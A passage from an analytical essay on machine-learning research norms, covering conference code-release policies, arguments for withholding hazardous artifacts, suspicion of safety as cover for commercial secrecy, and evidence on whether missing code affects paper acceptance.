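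Langford also argued that one rule cannot suit every kind of paper. Algorithm papers propose a better way to solve a class of problems, and code is usually a natural part of the contribution. In theory papers, the algorithm may only illustrate a proof, so implementing it can waste everyone's time. Application papers address one particular task, and their data may be private or their computing needs enormous. He compared the question to medicine, where a health authority that relied only on studies with fully public data would have to ignore most of the evidence.

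Instead, he wanted conferences to add options without taking any away. Reviewers could consult code as they would an appendix, when they had a question. Authors could use it to persuade sceptical reviewers, and their work would be easier to follow up. (His own most cited paper had come with code.) Authors who could not release anything would be no worse off than before. He saw no need to require code without evidence that reviewers were unable to weigh reproducibility against a paper's other merits, and he had not yet seen any.

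ICML's policy that year was close to what he wanted. The chairs had assured authors that credible papers could get in without code, and explained that code would help mainly by giving authors another chance to explain anything unclear in the paper. Authors who didn't submit code still took some risk, because reviewers decided what was credible.

That makes it hard to call the policy purely additive. Once some authors supply code and reviewers credit them for it, the others are worse off by comparison, even if no rule has changed for them.

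### A half-reviewed paper

A commenter on Langford's post made a different objection to the additive view. When conferences let theorists move their proofs into an optional appendix, authors in effect began to submit two half papers, and nobody had to review the half with the proofs. The commenter thought that a paper that depends on code reviewers may ignore has likewise not been fully reviewed, and that the conference should at least be open about that.

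The commenter mentioned a partial remedy used at leading programming languages conferences, where separate artifact evaluation committees test the code and award badges. But this duplicates work, the committee members tend to have less expertise than the main reviewers, and they cannot reject a paper. Someone in the thread replied that machine learning had grown too fast to find the extra reviewers. They added that reviewers consult appendices and would do the same with code, but conceded that nobody reviews either formally.

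The little evidence available supports the commenter. Hicsonmez and colleagues looked back at 74 submissions they had handled as area chairs at recent computer vision conferences, 16 of which came with some code. Those 16 received 48 reviews, and only two reviewers mentioned the code, just to say that they appreciated the effort. The sample is small and comes from one field, but it suggests that requiring authors to upload code would not lead reviewers to read it. The commenter also wants artifacts to be reviewed, not necessarily published, so authors could in principle meet that demand by showing them to reviewers in confidence.

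### Four objections from 2019

Pineau and colleagues also published the organisers' reply to each of the four common objections to the NeurIPS code policy.

The first was that some datasets are confidential, especially in medicine and finance. The organisers suggested that authors add results on a public dataset. Readers can then check whether the method works on the public data, but not whether it works on the hospital records the paper may be about.

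Companies also worried about proprietary software. The organisers replied that many authors from industry had submitted code anyway, and that papers from industry had a higher acceptance rate than papers from universities. This shows that the policy did not drive companies away, but not that those who kept their code private could have released it. Coakley and colleagues found no systematic difference between industry and academic papers in how fully they documented their experiments from 2014 to 2024, although industry papers have been ahead since 2018. One explanation they suggest is that companies may now mostly publish work that no longer gives them an edge.

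The organisers accepted that most people did not have the computing resources to rerun the largest experiments, but pointed out that other teams had reproduced AlphaGo (an earlier version of the Go program) and Google's language model BERT within months, if not weeks. So someone can check an expensive result, though its reviewers probably cannot. The cost of a full run is also a weak reason to keep code private, because people can read a program without running it.

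The last objection was that shared code spreads mistakes, since people who reuse a program inherit its errors. The organisers agreed that writing a new program from the paper's description is very valuable. But they compared code to a mathematical proof, which may also contain errors and is still much easier to check than to find. Their example was Fermat's last theorem, which went unproved for centuries.

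Neither the objections nor the replies mention misuse, although the issue had already come up. In his 2019 paper, Raff mentioned people who were trying to reproduce GPT-2, a language model about which OpenAI had withheld information on security grounds.

The policy contained many concessions. It applied only to papers with experiments on a new algorithm, which exempted the theorists Langford had mentioned. Authors could submit a clean rewrite in place of the code they had run. They could also leave out data, special hardware or paid software that the code depended on, if they explained what was missing and why. The organisers wrote that voluntary sharing seemed sufficient for now and that they were not necessarily aiming for 100% compliance, because it might not be desirable in some cases.

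### Whether code is the right thing to demand

In 2009 Drummond made a more basic objection, that rerunning someone's code proves very little. He called such reruns "replicability", which corresponds to what Pineau and colleagues call reproducibility. His example was the speed of light. In 1671 Rømer concluded from the eclipses of one of Jupiter's moons that light takes time to travel, but many astronomers preferred other explanations. Most accepted his conclusion only after 1729, when Bradley reached it from shifts in the apparent positions of stars. Bradley's evidence was convincing because it came from such a different experiment, whereas repeating Rømer's observations exactly would not have ruled out the rival explanations.

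On this view, a rerun mostly guards against fraud, which Drummond thought too rare to justify the work for authors and reviewers. He seems right that an independent test is stronger evidence than a rerun. But he underrated ordinary mistakes in experiments, such as training a model on some of its test data, and reading the code is a good way to find them.

Raff and Farris (2022), in *A Siren Song of Open Source Reproducibility*, went further and argued that releasing code can do harm. If authors publish only a description, other people have to rebuild the method from it, and descriptions that don't work fall out of use. If the code is public, people can use the method without understanding it, and the authors have less reason to write clearly. The main example is word2vec, an influential program from 2013 that represents words as lists of numbers. The code does not follow the steps described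 in the paper, but nobody publicly documented the mismatch for six years. Raff and Farris suspect that without the code, failed attempts to rebuild the method would have forced the authors to correct their description.

They admit that they have no strong evidence for this and don't know how to design a good experiment to get it. The example also weakens their case, because nobody could have discovered that the paper and the code disagreed if the code had been secret. Their practical advice is more convincing. They wanted conferences to create tracks for research on reproducibility and give reviewers clear standards for judging it, instead of a checkbox for code.

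### How the demand has grown

Some venues have since moved from encouraging authors to share code towards requiring it. According to Hicsonmez and colleagues, the database conference VLDB requires authors to submit code, as does the security conference ASIACCS unless they give a valid reason not to. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025) notes that IJCAI has added reproducibility scores to its review form. By contrast, the learning theory conference COLT asked for complete proofs and had no policy on sharing artifacts from 2020 to 2025, much as Langford would have wanted.

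Some individual researchers also apply pressure by refusing to compare their methods with any paper that lacks code, according to Hicsonmez and colleagues. Hicsonmez and colleagues don't go that far, but they have little patience for authors who say they need time to tidy their code, since AI coding assistants can now do much of that work.

Coakley and colleagues propose a middle position in which authors share by default and state why if they can't. This is close to what NeurIPS already asks for in its checklist. It also narrows the dispute, since few people on either side want to reject every paper without code. They disagree mainly about whether authors who don't release code owe an explanation, and how good it has to be.

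Stronger demands have not recently produced more code. Code release mostly stalled in 2025 by the counts of Hicsonmez and colleagues, although they describe a decline. Among the papers they could download, the share with public code stayed at 53% at ICLR and 44% at ICML between 2024 and 2025. It slipped from 51% to 49% at NeurIPS and from 46% to 44% at CVPR. Only ICCV, a vision conference held every two years, fell steeply, from 48% in 2023 to 41% in 2025.

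NeurIPS has done roughly what Raff and Farris asked for. For 2026 it made the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge an official track of the conference. The challenge grew out of the student projects at ICLR 2018, moved its publications to TMLR in 2023 and held its own conference at Princeton in 2025. The organisers explain in NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* that reproduction studies rarely impress reviewers who look for novelty, so researchers needed a better reward for doing them. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (2026) welcomes the new track as an important step, and proposes that publishers of conference proceedings set up a system for verifying code after publication.

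NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* requires studies to be accepted by TMLR first. A committee then checks that each study suits the track, and its authors present it in Sydney alongside the other NeurIPS papers, but it is not included in the NeurIPS proceedings. Studies may cover one paper or several, and may test AI tools that reproduce research automatically. The organisers value a careful study that fails to reproduce a result as highly as one that confirms it. They strongly recommend that authors share their code and deposit it in a permanent archive, but they do not require this, even in a track devoted to reproducibility.

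## The case for withholding hazardous details, and the suspicion it meets

The 2019 disputes over code were mostly about effort, ownership and privacy, but *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) had already discussed whether researchers should delay or withhold some AI findings for security reasons. According to the report, researchers who withheld results at the time usually did so to protect intellectual property. Some authors still consider parts of their work too dangerous to publish, and some of their readers suspect that "safety" is an excuse for commercial secrecy.

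### Publishing the finding without the dangerous part

Supporters of withholding point out that the code that lets one team check a result also lets others build on it or misuse it. For most papers misuse is hardly a concern, since a better way to classify galaxies, for example, is of no use to a fraudster. But a few artifacts would save a misuser so much work that the harm would outweigh the benefit to everyone else. In those cases, supporters argue, authors should publish the finding and withhold the hazardous part.

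*Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (Hagendorff, 2019) describes two cases in which researchers withheld hazardous details. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built Pluribus, a program that plays poker better than professionals. They published pseudocode but not the full program, to avoid harming poker players and online poker companies. John Leuner repeated a study in which Michal Kosinski and Yilun Wang had used neural networks to infer people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. He confirmed the result but did not disclose the source of his data. Kosinski and Wang had defended publishing their findings by arguing that people and lawmakers cannot guard against a threat they don't know about. Leuner kept that warning public while making the tool a little harder to copy.

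Researchers can't always separate a finding from its danger. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, distinguish between product, data and attention hazards. A product hazard is software that people with little skill can immediately use for harm. A data hazard is code, training data, weights or similar material that helps people who have some technical ability but no access to good researchers. An attention hazard is an idea that misusers may not have thought of, such as using a cloned voice to trick someone over the telephone. Withholding an artifact does not reduce an attention hazard, and a paper that explains at length why its model is dangerous might make it worse. But silence has a drawback too, since telephone companies may not bother to stop callers from faking their numbers unless the public is worried about voice cloning.

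A hazard causes lasting harm only if misusers know about it, can use it, and find it worthwhile. Ovadya and Whittlestone give the example of Face2Face, a technique for changing a person's facial expressions in video in real time. Its developers did not share their code, and three years later nobody had turned it into an easy-to-use product, which made harmful use much less likely. Wider access is also hard to reverse, an effect they call the access ratchet. This is probably the strongest reason for caution, since a team that withholds its weights can still publish them later.

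Ovadya and Whittlestone did not recommend a particular policy, and they acknowledged the difficulties of restricting release. Two papers that are harmless alone can be dangerous together. A field can also become dangerous through many small advances, none of which is an obvious place to stop. Restricting release may concentrate power in a few research groups and frighten the public by making an advance seem more threatening than it is. Another group may publish the same work anyway.

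Hagendorff replies that researchers copy one another's restraint, and that nobody can be certain another group will make the same discovery. The second point is sound, but the studies he cites on imitation include work on solar panels and sustainable diets, which is weak evidence about rival laboratories. Neither paper measured how much misuse withholding prevents.

### Hagendorff's criteria

Hagendorff wanted machine learning to have the kind of debate about publication limits that computer security and biotechnology already had. He proposed five criteria for assessing risky knowledge.

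| Criterion | One end of the scale | The other end |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude of harm | Minor harm to individuals, at low cost | Casualties or major harm to whole societies |
| Imminence | Misusers could obtain the knowledge only in the remote future | They already have it or soon could |
| Ease of access | People know that it exists, or can buy what they need | It is secret, or the hardware, software and data are hard to get |
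| Skill needed | Beginners can manage with a manual or ready-made software | Only highly skilled people can manage |
| Awareness | Nobody foresaw the knowledge or its misuse | People can easily notice it |

He also asks how likely the harm is, whether it would be permanent, whether anyone could trace its source and whether victims could get redress.

The criteria work well as a list of things to consider, but Hagendorff gives no weights or threshold, and ease of access can count for or against withholding. If many similar voice-cloning models are already free to download, fraud is more likely, but withholding one more model will achieve little, whereas withholding the team's model could make a real difference if it is the first of its kind. Authors therefore need to ask how much their own release would add, as well as how dangerous the capability is.

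Hagendorff also ranks what authors can publish, from least to most useful to a misuser: an idea, a concept paper, pseudocode, a detailed paper, training data, trained models, source code and a ready-made product. The order won't suit every paper. If a model costs millions to train, its weights are probably more useful to a misuser than its source code.

Hagendorff doubts that responsible disclosure, as practised in computer security, will always work in machine learning, because there may be no flaw to fix. For example, no software update will stop people from being fooled by a convincing fake voice. He concludes that in certain areas researchers should not do the work or should not publish it, which is a much stronger demand than withholding code, data or a model.

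### What researchers thought authors should share

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, report a survey from September and October 2019. They emailed 3,030 people with papers accepted at NeurIPS or ICML in 2015 or 2018, and 524 (17%) answered at least part of the survey. Each respondent saw three of seven aspects of research and rated how openly authors should share them, from 0 (it doesn't matter) to 5 (authors must share it every time). A 3 meant authors should be encouraged to share, and a 4 meant they would need a very strong reason not to.

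| Aspect of research | Mean score |
|---|---|
| High-level description of methods | 4.81 |
| Results | 4.63 |
| Detailed description of methods | 4.52 |
| Algorithms | 4.30 |
| Code | 3.74 |
| Training data | 3.54 |
| Trained model | 3.46 |

For a high-level description of methods, 84% of respondents chose the top score, compared with 22% for the trained model. Respondents felt most strongly about the finding and the method, and least about the artifacts, which fits the argument for withholding. But Zhang and colleagues did not ask about dangerous work in this question, and respondents may have scored trained models low because models are expensive to share or belong to an employer. The high score for detailed descriptions also counts against withholding when the hazardous detail is a recipe.

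In the same survey, 59% agreed that research institutions should practise pre-publication review of work that might do harm, and 33% disagreed. Zhang and colleagues defined such a review as a discussion of at least an hour that includes the lead and senior authors and can lead to real decisions, such as not publishing part of the work. Respondents who knew more about AI safety, or wanted it prioritised more, supported review more strongly, but they did not differ significantly from the others in how openly they wanted authors to share their work.

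These answers are now seven years old. The survey took place during OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, and language models have become far more capable since. Respondents were also more likely to be academics than non-respondents were, and their work was less cited.

A smaller survey suggests that concern about misuse often doesn't lead to action. *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) reports responses collected between April and June 2022 from people who work on language technology. Of the 48 who completed the survey, 77% considered dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always. Asked what they did to prevent misuse, 31.8% said they did nothing, and 22.7% said they chose tasks that seemed hard to misuse. Some limited access to their artifacts, though Kaffee and colleagues note that this can also keep out legitimate users.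 Another 208 people started the survey but didn't finish it. Those who cared about misuse were probably more likely to finish, so the share who do nothing may be higher in the field as a whole.

### Safety or commercial secrecy

Outsiders cannot tell whether researchers are withholding details for safety or for profit. In February 2019, OpenAI announced that it would not immediately release the full version of GPT-2 because of concerns about malicious use. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) reports that many prominent researchers were very critical of the decision. One of them, Zachary Lipton, suggested that withholding the model was either futile or a disingenuous way to create hype. Hagendorff also accepted that researchers might withhold results, or show them only to certain colleagues and journalists, as a marketing strategy.

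Four years later, in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models as its reason for leaving out the model's size, hardware, training method, computing power and dataset construction. It did not specify which reason applied to which omission, and perhaps it couldn't have, since a full account that might have helped another group build an equally capable model without safeguards would also have helped OpenAI's competitors. OpenAI planned to show more details to third parties who could advise it on how to weigh these considerations against the scientific value of openness.

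Some people in the industry were unimpressed. Anton Wiehe, cofounder of the German start-up AdaLab, suggested asking OpenAI whether it would consider changing its name (Fortune, 2023). Fortune also quoted an interview in which Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said of the company's change of approach, "We were wrong." He argued that open-sourcing AI makes no sense if it will eventually be extremely powerful, which is an argument more about future systems than about the models of 2023.

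In a transcript from STVP (2024), an entrepreneurship programme at Stanford University, an interviewer asked a speaker whether safety or the need for money from Microsoft and others had driven the decision to close models. The speaker replied that the field was still in a "competitive phase" and that models were not yet capable enough for safety to be the main reason, but expected it to become so as capabilities grew.

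Conference reviewers have even less information, because submissions are usually anonymous and a checklist justification may be only a sentence long. In *Grounded Answers for Multi-agent Decision-making Problem through Generative World Model*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained a model to simulate battles in the computer game StarCraft. On the NeurIPS checklist, they answered "no" to open data and code, explaining that they wanted any future release to be "respectful, safe, and responsible" without naming a threat. Under safeguards, they wrote that they did not use a pretrained model, which might generate unsafe images. The team may well have had good reasons for withholding the data and code, but a reviewer can't tell what they were from these answers.

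Many papers give no reason, even when their subject is hacking. In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito (2025) examined 54 papers on AI agents that attack computer systems with little or no human help, usually to test their security. Happe and Cito have since extended the study to mid-2026.

| What the papers did | Number of papers |
|---|---|
| Released the code | 21 |
| Published attack prompts but not the full code | 6 |
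| Withheld the code or gated access, for stated security reasons | 4 |
| Did not mention whether the code was available | 23 |

Of the 27 papers that released neither code nor prompts, only four described this as a security measure. Dual use was mentioned in 70% of the papers that released either, against 44% of those that released neither. One would expect the opposite if caution were the usual reason for withholding them.

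Still, a hazard can be real even when the company withholding the details has a commercial motive. If a company's weights would help people commit fraud, that danger exists whether or not the company also profits from keeping them secret. The motive matters more to a conference that wants to be lenient towards authors who withhold for safety, because leniency gives every company a reason to cite safety.

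### How authors can make the reason credible

Reviewers cannot inspect authors' motives for withholding details, so authors have to offer something reviewers can assess. The most useful thing is probably a threat model that explains who might misuse the work, what the withheld detail would let those people do, and what they could already do without it.

For *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a program that copies itself from one computer to another and uses a language model to plan its attacks, and tested it on an isolated network. In a discussion of misuse before the introduction, they list the kinds of detail they removed, including parts of the agent's design and the tools it can use, and explain that they considered how each omission would affect other researchers' ability to understand the threat. They also chose not to make the program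 better at hiding unless the demonstration required it. Before publishing, they consulted university officials and informed several Canadian government bodies.

The team plans to publish its test environment and document its containment practices, and it is working with its university on a process for vetted researchers to request the code. This approach is more persuasive than a bare appeal to responsibility, because outsiders can object to specific omissions. But the access process was not yet in place when the preprint appeared, so readers had to take much of the experiment on trust.

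Gated access also provides some evidence of motive, because a company with a trade secret is unlikely to want to share it with outsiders. The evidence is weaker if the company chooses the outsiders itself. Ovadya and Whittlestone suggested several arrangements, including case-by-case approval and a system in which organisations that pass an audit get access to everything up to a certain level of risk. They wanted proper vetting systems because researchers were often just googling the people who asked for their models.

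Setting a date to reconsider withholding details is a very small burden on authors. Ovadya and Whittlestone describe periodic evaluation, in which a team reassesses the risk at fixed intervals, such as every two months. A team can also wait for an event, such as another group publishing the same technology. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four stages between February and November 2019. A review date doesn't oblige a team to release anything, but if the team lets the date pass without comment, critics have better grounds for suspicion.

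All these measures still leave the decision with the authors. Whittlestone and Ovadya wanted established processes and institutions to govern that decision, so that laboratories "cannot use misuse as an excuse" to hoard their advances. The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues gives some idea of whom researchers would accept in that role. Respondents trusted non-governmental scientific organisations and intergovernmental research bodies more than any technology company to shape AI in the public interest. The organisations that run conferences arguably belong in the first group.

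### What advocates want from conferences

Most of the proposals would have conferences ask authors better questions. Kaffee and colleagues drafted eight questions about dual use to add to existing checklists, such as whether anyone could use the artifacts for surveillance, military purposes or disinformation, and whether an ethics board had reviewed them. Happe and Cito looked at the 2026 ethics rules of six security conferences, all of which reserve the right to reject papers that don't comply. One of them, USENIX Security, requires authors to list their mitigations or state which risks remain. Happe and Cito suspect that authors will satisfy such rules by describing risks without reducing them. They want conferences to ask explicitly about the conditions of release and advice for defenders.

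*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) proposes adding a field to the submission form where authors would describe foreseeable military applications and recommend conditions of use. Its claim that large AI conferences do not systematically assess dual-use risks is a bit too sweeping, given the NeurIPS checklist and ethics reviews. Conditions of use are a poor substitute for withholding, because people who intend to break the law can ignore them.

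These proposals do not address the points a paper may lose because its authors withheld something. Hagendorff comes closer, observing that scientific careers depend on publications, so authors who hold work back for safety lose reputation. He says the field has to consider how to compensate them, and suggests that journal editors could ask for staged or delayed publication instead of rejecting a risky paper.

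The argument for withholding implies a more specific rule, a hazard exemption. Conferences would list the risk of misuse as an accepted reason for not sharing an artifact, as IJCAI already lists privacy and ownership, and would tell reviewers not to lower a paper's score for a properly justified omission. In return, they could require a threat model, a list of what is missing, some form of access for vetted researchers and a date for reviewing the decision to withhold.

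Such a rule could protect authors from losing credit only because an artifact is missing, but it could not require reviewers to believe a result they cannot check. Reviewers would also need help judging whether a threat model is realistic, since few machine learning researchers are experts on fraud or disinformation. Ovadya and Whittlestone suggested leaving risk assessment to subject experts, and possibly paying for it.

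## Whether leaving out code lowers a paper's chances

A hazard exemption would help authors only if leaving out code lowers their papers' chances. The most detailed data come from checklist answers at NeurIPS 2019 and at four conferences on language technology in 2020 and 2021. A more recent study covers ICLR submissions up to 2025. In all of them, papers with code did at least slightly better. It is much less clear that the code was the reason, and none of the studies separates authors who withheld code for safety from those who withheld it for other reasons.

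### Reviewer scores at NeurIPS 2019

Pineau and colleagues compared authors' checklist answers about code with their papers' scores. Papers with code at submission scored higher, and if code and scores were unrelated, a difference that large would occur by chance less than once in 100 million times (p < 10⁻⁸).

A p-value doesn't measure the size of a difference, and Pineau and colleagues don't report the two groups' average scores. NeurIPS had 6,743 submissions that year, enough for even a correlation of about 0.07 (where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) to produce such a p-value. The advantage was almost certainly real, but it may have been small.

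NeurIPS did not expect reviewers to use code when judging whether the work was sound, but many looked at it anyway, according to its reviewer survey.

| Reviewers' answer | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The paper came with code | 5,298 | About a quarter of all reviews |
| I looked at the code | 2,255 | 43% of cases with code |
| The code was useful in guiding my review | 1,315 | 58% of those who looked, or 25% of cases with code |
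| There was no code, but I wished for it | 3,881 | About a quarter of reviews without code |

The first and last shares are rough because Pineau and colleagues do not give the total number of reviews. NeurIPS (2019) put it at more than 20,000 in a post on that year's data, which leaves about 15,000 reviews of papers without code if every reviewer answered the question.

In three out of four cases with code, the reviewer either did not open the code or did not find it useful, so its contents can't have raised those scores. Its presence might have, by suggesting that the authors had nothing to hide. The 3,881 wishes for code are weak evidence of a penalty for leaving it out, because a reviewer can wish for code and still recommend the paper. ICML asked its reviewers a similar question in 2019, and Magnusson and colleagues report that 18.3% of those surveyed had been able to look at code and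 found it useful.

### More reproducible, but hardly more likely to get in

Magnusson and colleagues studied the checklist used at EMNLP 2020, EMNLP 2021, NAACL 2021 and ACL 2021, four large conferences on language technology. Authors had to complete it to submit a paper but could answer "no", and reviewers could see the answers. The four conferences received 13,655 submissions. Excluding those withdrawn or rejected without review left 10,405 sets of answers. The researchers counted a paper as accepted if it got into the main conference or into Findings, a companion publication at three of the four conferences.

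At NAACL and ACL 2021, reviewers rated each paper's reproducibility from 1 to 5, based on whether other researchers could reproduce or verify the results. Papers whose authors reported on the checklist that they linked to code averaged 0.30 points higher than papers whose authors answered "no", the largest gap for any checklist item.

Acceptance rates were nearly the same for papers with and without code. Authors reported a link to code for 45.9% of all submissions and 47.5% of accepted ones. With an overall acceptance rate of 39.4%, this implies that about 41% of papers with a link were accepted, compared with 38% of the rest. At ACL 2021, papers with a link did slightly worse than average, though the difference was within the margin of error.

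The two results are compatible, partly because a difference of 0.30 is small on a five-point scale. It would arise if three reviewers in ten gave one point more and the other seven gave the same score. Reviewers also weigh things other than reproducibility. Magnusson and colleagues found that a paper's chances rose with its reproducibility score, but much more slowly than with the reviewers' overall recommendation. A reviewer might well give a paper 3 for reproducibility instead of 4 and still recommend it because the idea is new.

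The reproducibility score also reflects reviewers' impressions, since they did not try to reproduce anything. Some may have raised the score simply because they saw a link. If so, they had little reason to change their minds about the rest of the paper.

Missing data may matter more than missing code, at least when authors also say little about the data. About 37% of papers that collected new data were accepted, 5.1 percentage points below the rate for other papers. About one in eleven of the papers with new data neither shared it nor described how it was collected, and only 28.9% of those were accepted. A team that withholds a dataset for safety can usually still describe how it collected the data, and doing so may improve its chances, although papers that leave out the description may also be weaker in other ways.

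### Correcting for overstated answers

All of this relies on what authors said about their own papers. Magnusson and colleagues could not check the answers, so they borrowed the rate at which NeurIPS reviewers had confirmed authors' reports of code in 2019, which was 71.5%:

45.9% × 0.715 ≈ 32.8%

On this estimate, about a third of submissions actually had code, rather than nearly half. Magnusson and colleagues describe the 32.8% as an estimate for accepted papers, but it is calculated from 45.9%, the share for all submissions. The same calculation with the 47.5% for accepted papers gives 34.0%.

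Either figure could be off by a fair amount. Some NeurIPS reviewers may have overlooked code that was there, which would make the correction too large. Authors also interpreted the question differently. NAACL recommended a link for the camera-ready version but only welcomed one at submission, and comments on the checklists show that some authors who planned to release their code later answered "yes" while others answered "no".

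Between 4.5% and 7.3% of the submissions at each conference had "yes" for every checklist item, and their acceptance rates were 3 to 10 points below average. A few authors probably ticked "yes" without considering each item. Magnusson and colleagues take the lower rates as a sign that reviewers judged the paper and not the checklist. The answer itself seems to have little effect on acceptance, which is reassuring for authors who honestly answer "no".

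Wrong "yes" answers also make any real advantage of including code look smaller, because they count papers without code among those with it. Suppose 28.5% of the "yes" answers were wrong, all the other answers were right, and the papers with wrong answers were accepted at the same rate as others without code. The true gap in acceptance rates would then be about 3.5 percentage points instead of 2.5, which is still small.

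### Larger gaps at ICML and ICLR

The gap was larger at ICML 2019, where code availability was a factor in acceptance decisions. Code accompanied 36% of all submissions and 43% of accepted papers. Given the overall acceptance rate of 22.6%, papers with code had about a 27% chance of acceptance, compared with about 20% for papers without it. Most accepted papers had still been submitted without code, in line with ICML's assurance to authors.

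The largest gap in acceptance rates comes from ICLR. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (Jung, Pyeon and colleagues, 2025) analysed 28,086 submissions from 2017 to 2025. Of the papers with code, data or other supplementary material, 43.96% were accepted, compared with 32.54% of those with none.

| Conferences | What counted as code | Acceptance rate with it | Acceptance rate without it |
|---|---|---|---|
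| ICML 2019 | Code at submission | About 27% | About 20% |
| Four language conferences, 2020–2021 | Authors reported a link | About 41% | About 38% |
| ICLR 2017–2025 | Any code, data or supplementary material | 44% | 33% |

(The language and ICLR figures leave out withdrawn papers, so their acceptance rates are not comparable with ICML's. The gaps are easier to compare.)

Jung and colleagues report an odds ratio of 1.626 for the ICLR gap. Papers with supporting material had about 78 acceptances for every 100 rejections, compared with about 48 for papers without it, so their odds of acceptance were about 1.6 times as high. They call this material a "decisive trust signal" for reviewers and advise authors to provide it, though they acknowledge that their results are correlations.

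The advice may be good, but "decisive" is too strong. The odds ratio matches the one calculated from the two raw percentages, so it isn't adjusted for topic, authors or year. The year could matter a lot, because the acceptance rate in the same data rose from 31% in 2020 to 43% in 2025. If authors also attached supplementary files more often in the later years, some of the gap is due to the year of submission. Supplementary files may also contain extra proofs or experiments, which could help a paper even if it has no code.

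### Why papers with code might do better anyway

A team that has time to package its code before the deadline has probably also had time to repeat its experiments and tidy its text. Reviewers would then prefer its paper even if they never noticed the code.

Data from language conferences provide some evidence that papers without code often lack other things reviewers want. Among submissions without code, only 29.8% reported every checklist item about computing cost, such as running time and model size, and 21.2% reported none. Papers with more "yes" answers on the checklist also tended to be accepted more often. When Magnusson and colleagues grouped papers by their number of "yes" answers, that number accounted for about half of the variation in acceptance rates between groups. A simple comparison of papers with and without code therefore overstates the effect of leaving out code, because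 it includes the effects of these other omissions.

The NeurIPS chairs faced the same problem with preprints, papers that authors put online before or during review. Papers that at least one reviewer had seen online were accepted 34% of the time, compared with 17% for papers whose authors had not posted them. The chairs declined to draw a conclusion, because authors may post their better papers, or reviewers may favour well-known names. The gap is wider than any of the gaps for code, yet few people would conclude that posting a preprint doubles a paper's chances.

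Industry papers distort the comparison in the opposite direction. *Machine Learning Reproducibility*, a talk by Pineau and Sinha (2019) on the NeurIPS results, showed that papers whose first or last author worked in industry came with code less often at submission than academic papers, yet had a higher acceptance rate. Most of those industry authors reported code by the camera-ready deadline, so answering "no" at submission often meant that the code would come later.

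An example with invented numbers shows how this can hide a penalty.

| | With code | Accepted | Without code | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University papers | 600 | 132 (22%) | 400 | 72 (18%) |
| Industry papers | 100 | 32 (32%) | 300 | 84 (28%) |
| All papers | 700 | 164 (23.4%) | 700 | 156 (22.3%) |

Among both industry papers and other papers, those without code have an acceptance rate four percentage points lower. The gap across all papers is only about one point, because papers without code are more likely to come from industry, and industry papers do well for other reasons. A similar effect could help explain why the language conferences show so little difference, but Magnusson and colleagues had no information about authors and could not check.

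One bias makes providing code look more beneficial than it is, another makes it look less beneficial, and nobody has measured which is stronger. Topic also complicates the comparison, because about 9% of NeurIPS submissions in 2019 listed theory as their main subject, and many of those had no experiments to provide code for. Pineau and colleagues warned that it was too early to rule out such explanations for the links between checklist answers and acceptance.

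Any one team would also struggle to notice a difference of a few points, because reviewing is so inconsistent. In 2014, NeurIPS gave a tenth of its submissions to two independent groups of reviewers. The groups disagreed on about a quarter of the papers, and one group rejected 57% of the papers the other had accepted.

### What reviewers write about missing code

Reviews could be more informative than acceptance rates, because reviewers sometimes give their reasons. The only known recent evidence of this kind comes from Hicsonmez and colleagues, who looked back at just 74 computer vision submissions, 58 of which had no code. They mention only one reviewer who complained about missing code, saying that reviewers needed it "for verification". Several others asked when the authors planned to release their code, and apparently trusted them to do so.

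Hicsonmez and colleagues note that reviewers sometimes count a promise of code in a paper's favour, even though repositories marked "code coming soon" for over a year are easy to find. A team that considers its code too dangerous to release can't honestly make that promise, so it may look worse to reviewers than a careless team that makes the promise and forgets about it.

Papers without public artifacts are certainly not rare. These are the shares that Hicsonmez and colleagues' counts give for accepted papers in 2025:

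| Conference | Public code | Public weights |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 53% | 23% |
| NeurIPS | 49% | 17% |
| ICML | 44% | 16% |
| CVPR | 44% | 26% |
| ICCV | 41% | 25% |

At every conference, about three-quarters or more of the accepted papers had no public weights. Many of those papers had no trained model to share, so the second column overstates how often authors held weights back. Still, requiring public weights would have excluded most of the accepted papers. The counts can't show whether missing artifacts lower a paper's chances, because they leave out rejected papers. They also record what was public after the conference, and authors often add code after acceptance.

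### Authors who withhold for safety

The checklists of 2019 to 2021 had no question about misuse, so a "no" to code could mean anything from company secrecy to fear of misuse. Authors could explain their answers in a comment, but neither Pineau and colleagues nor Magnusson and colleagues sorted the answers by reason. Neither did Jung and colleagues for ICLR or Hicsonmez and colleagues for their 74 submissions. No known analysis from 2024 to 2026 isolates papers that withheld code for safety reasons.

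The averages for all papers without code are a poor guide to how papers that withhold code for safety reasons fare, because those papers are probably a tiny fraction of the total. Even among the studies of hacking agents that Happe and Cito examined, only four gave security reasons for withholding or restricting code. Reviewers could treat all such papers harshly, or all generously, without visibly changing the averages.

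Reviewers could plausibly treat papers that withhold code for safety reasons better or worse than average. A reviewer who finds the danger convincing may forgive the missing code and even credit the authors for their care. Another may suspect a marketing trick, or flag the paper for an ethics review that nobody would have thought of if the authors hadn't mentioned misuse.

Partial release makes the effect of leaving out code even harder to measure. The image team that published its evaluation code but withheld its weights and final training script could easily count as a team with code at the language conferences, and any supplementary file would put it in the better-performing group at ICLR. A reviewer might still mark the paper down for the missing weights. The comparison would then count that penalty as a poor result for a paper with code, making the measured gap smaller.

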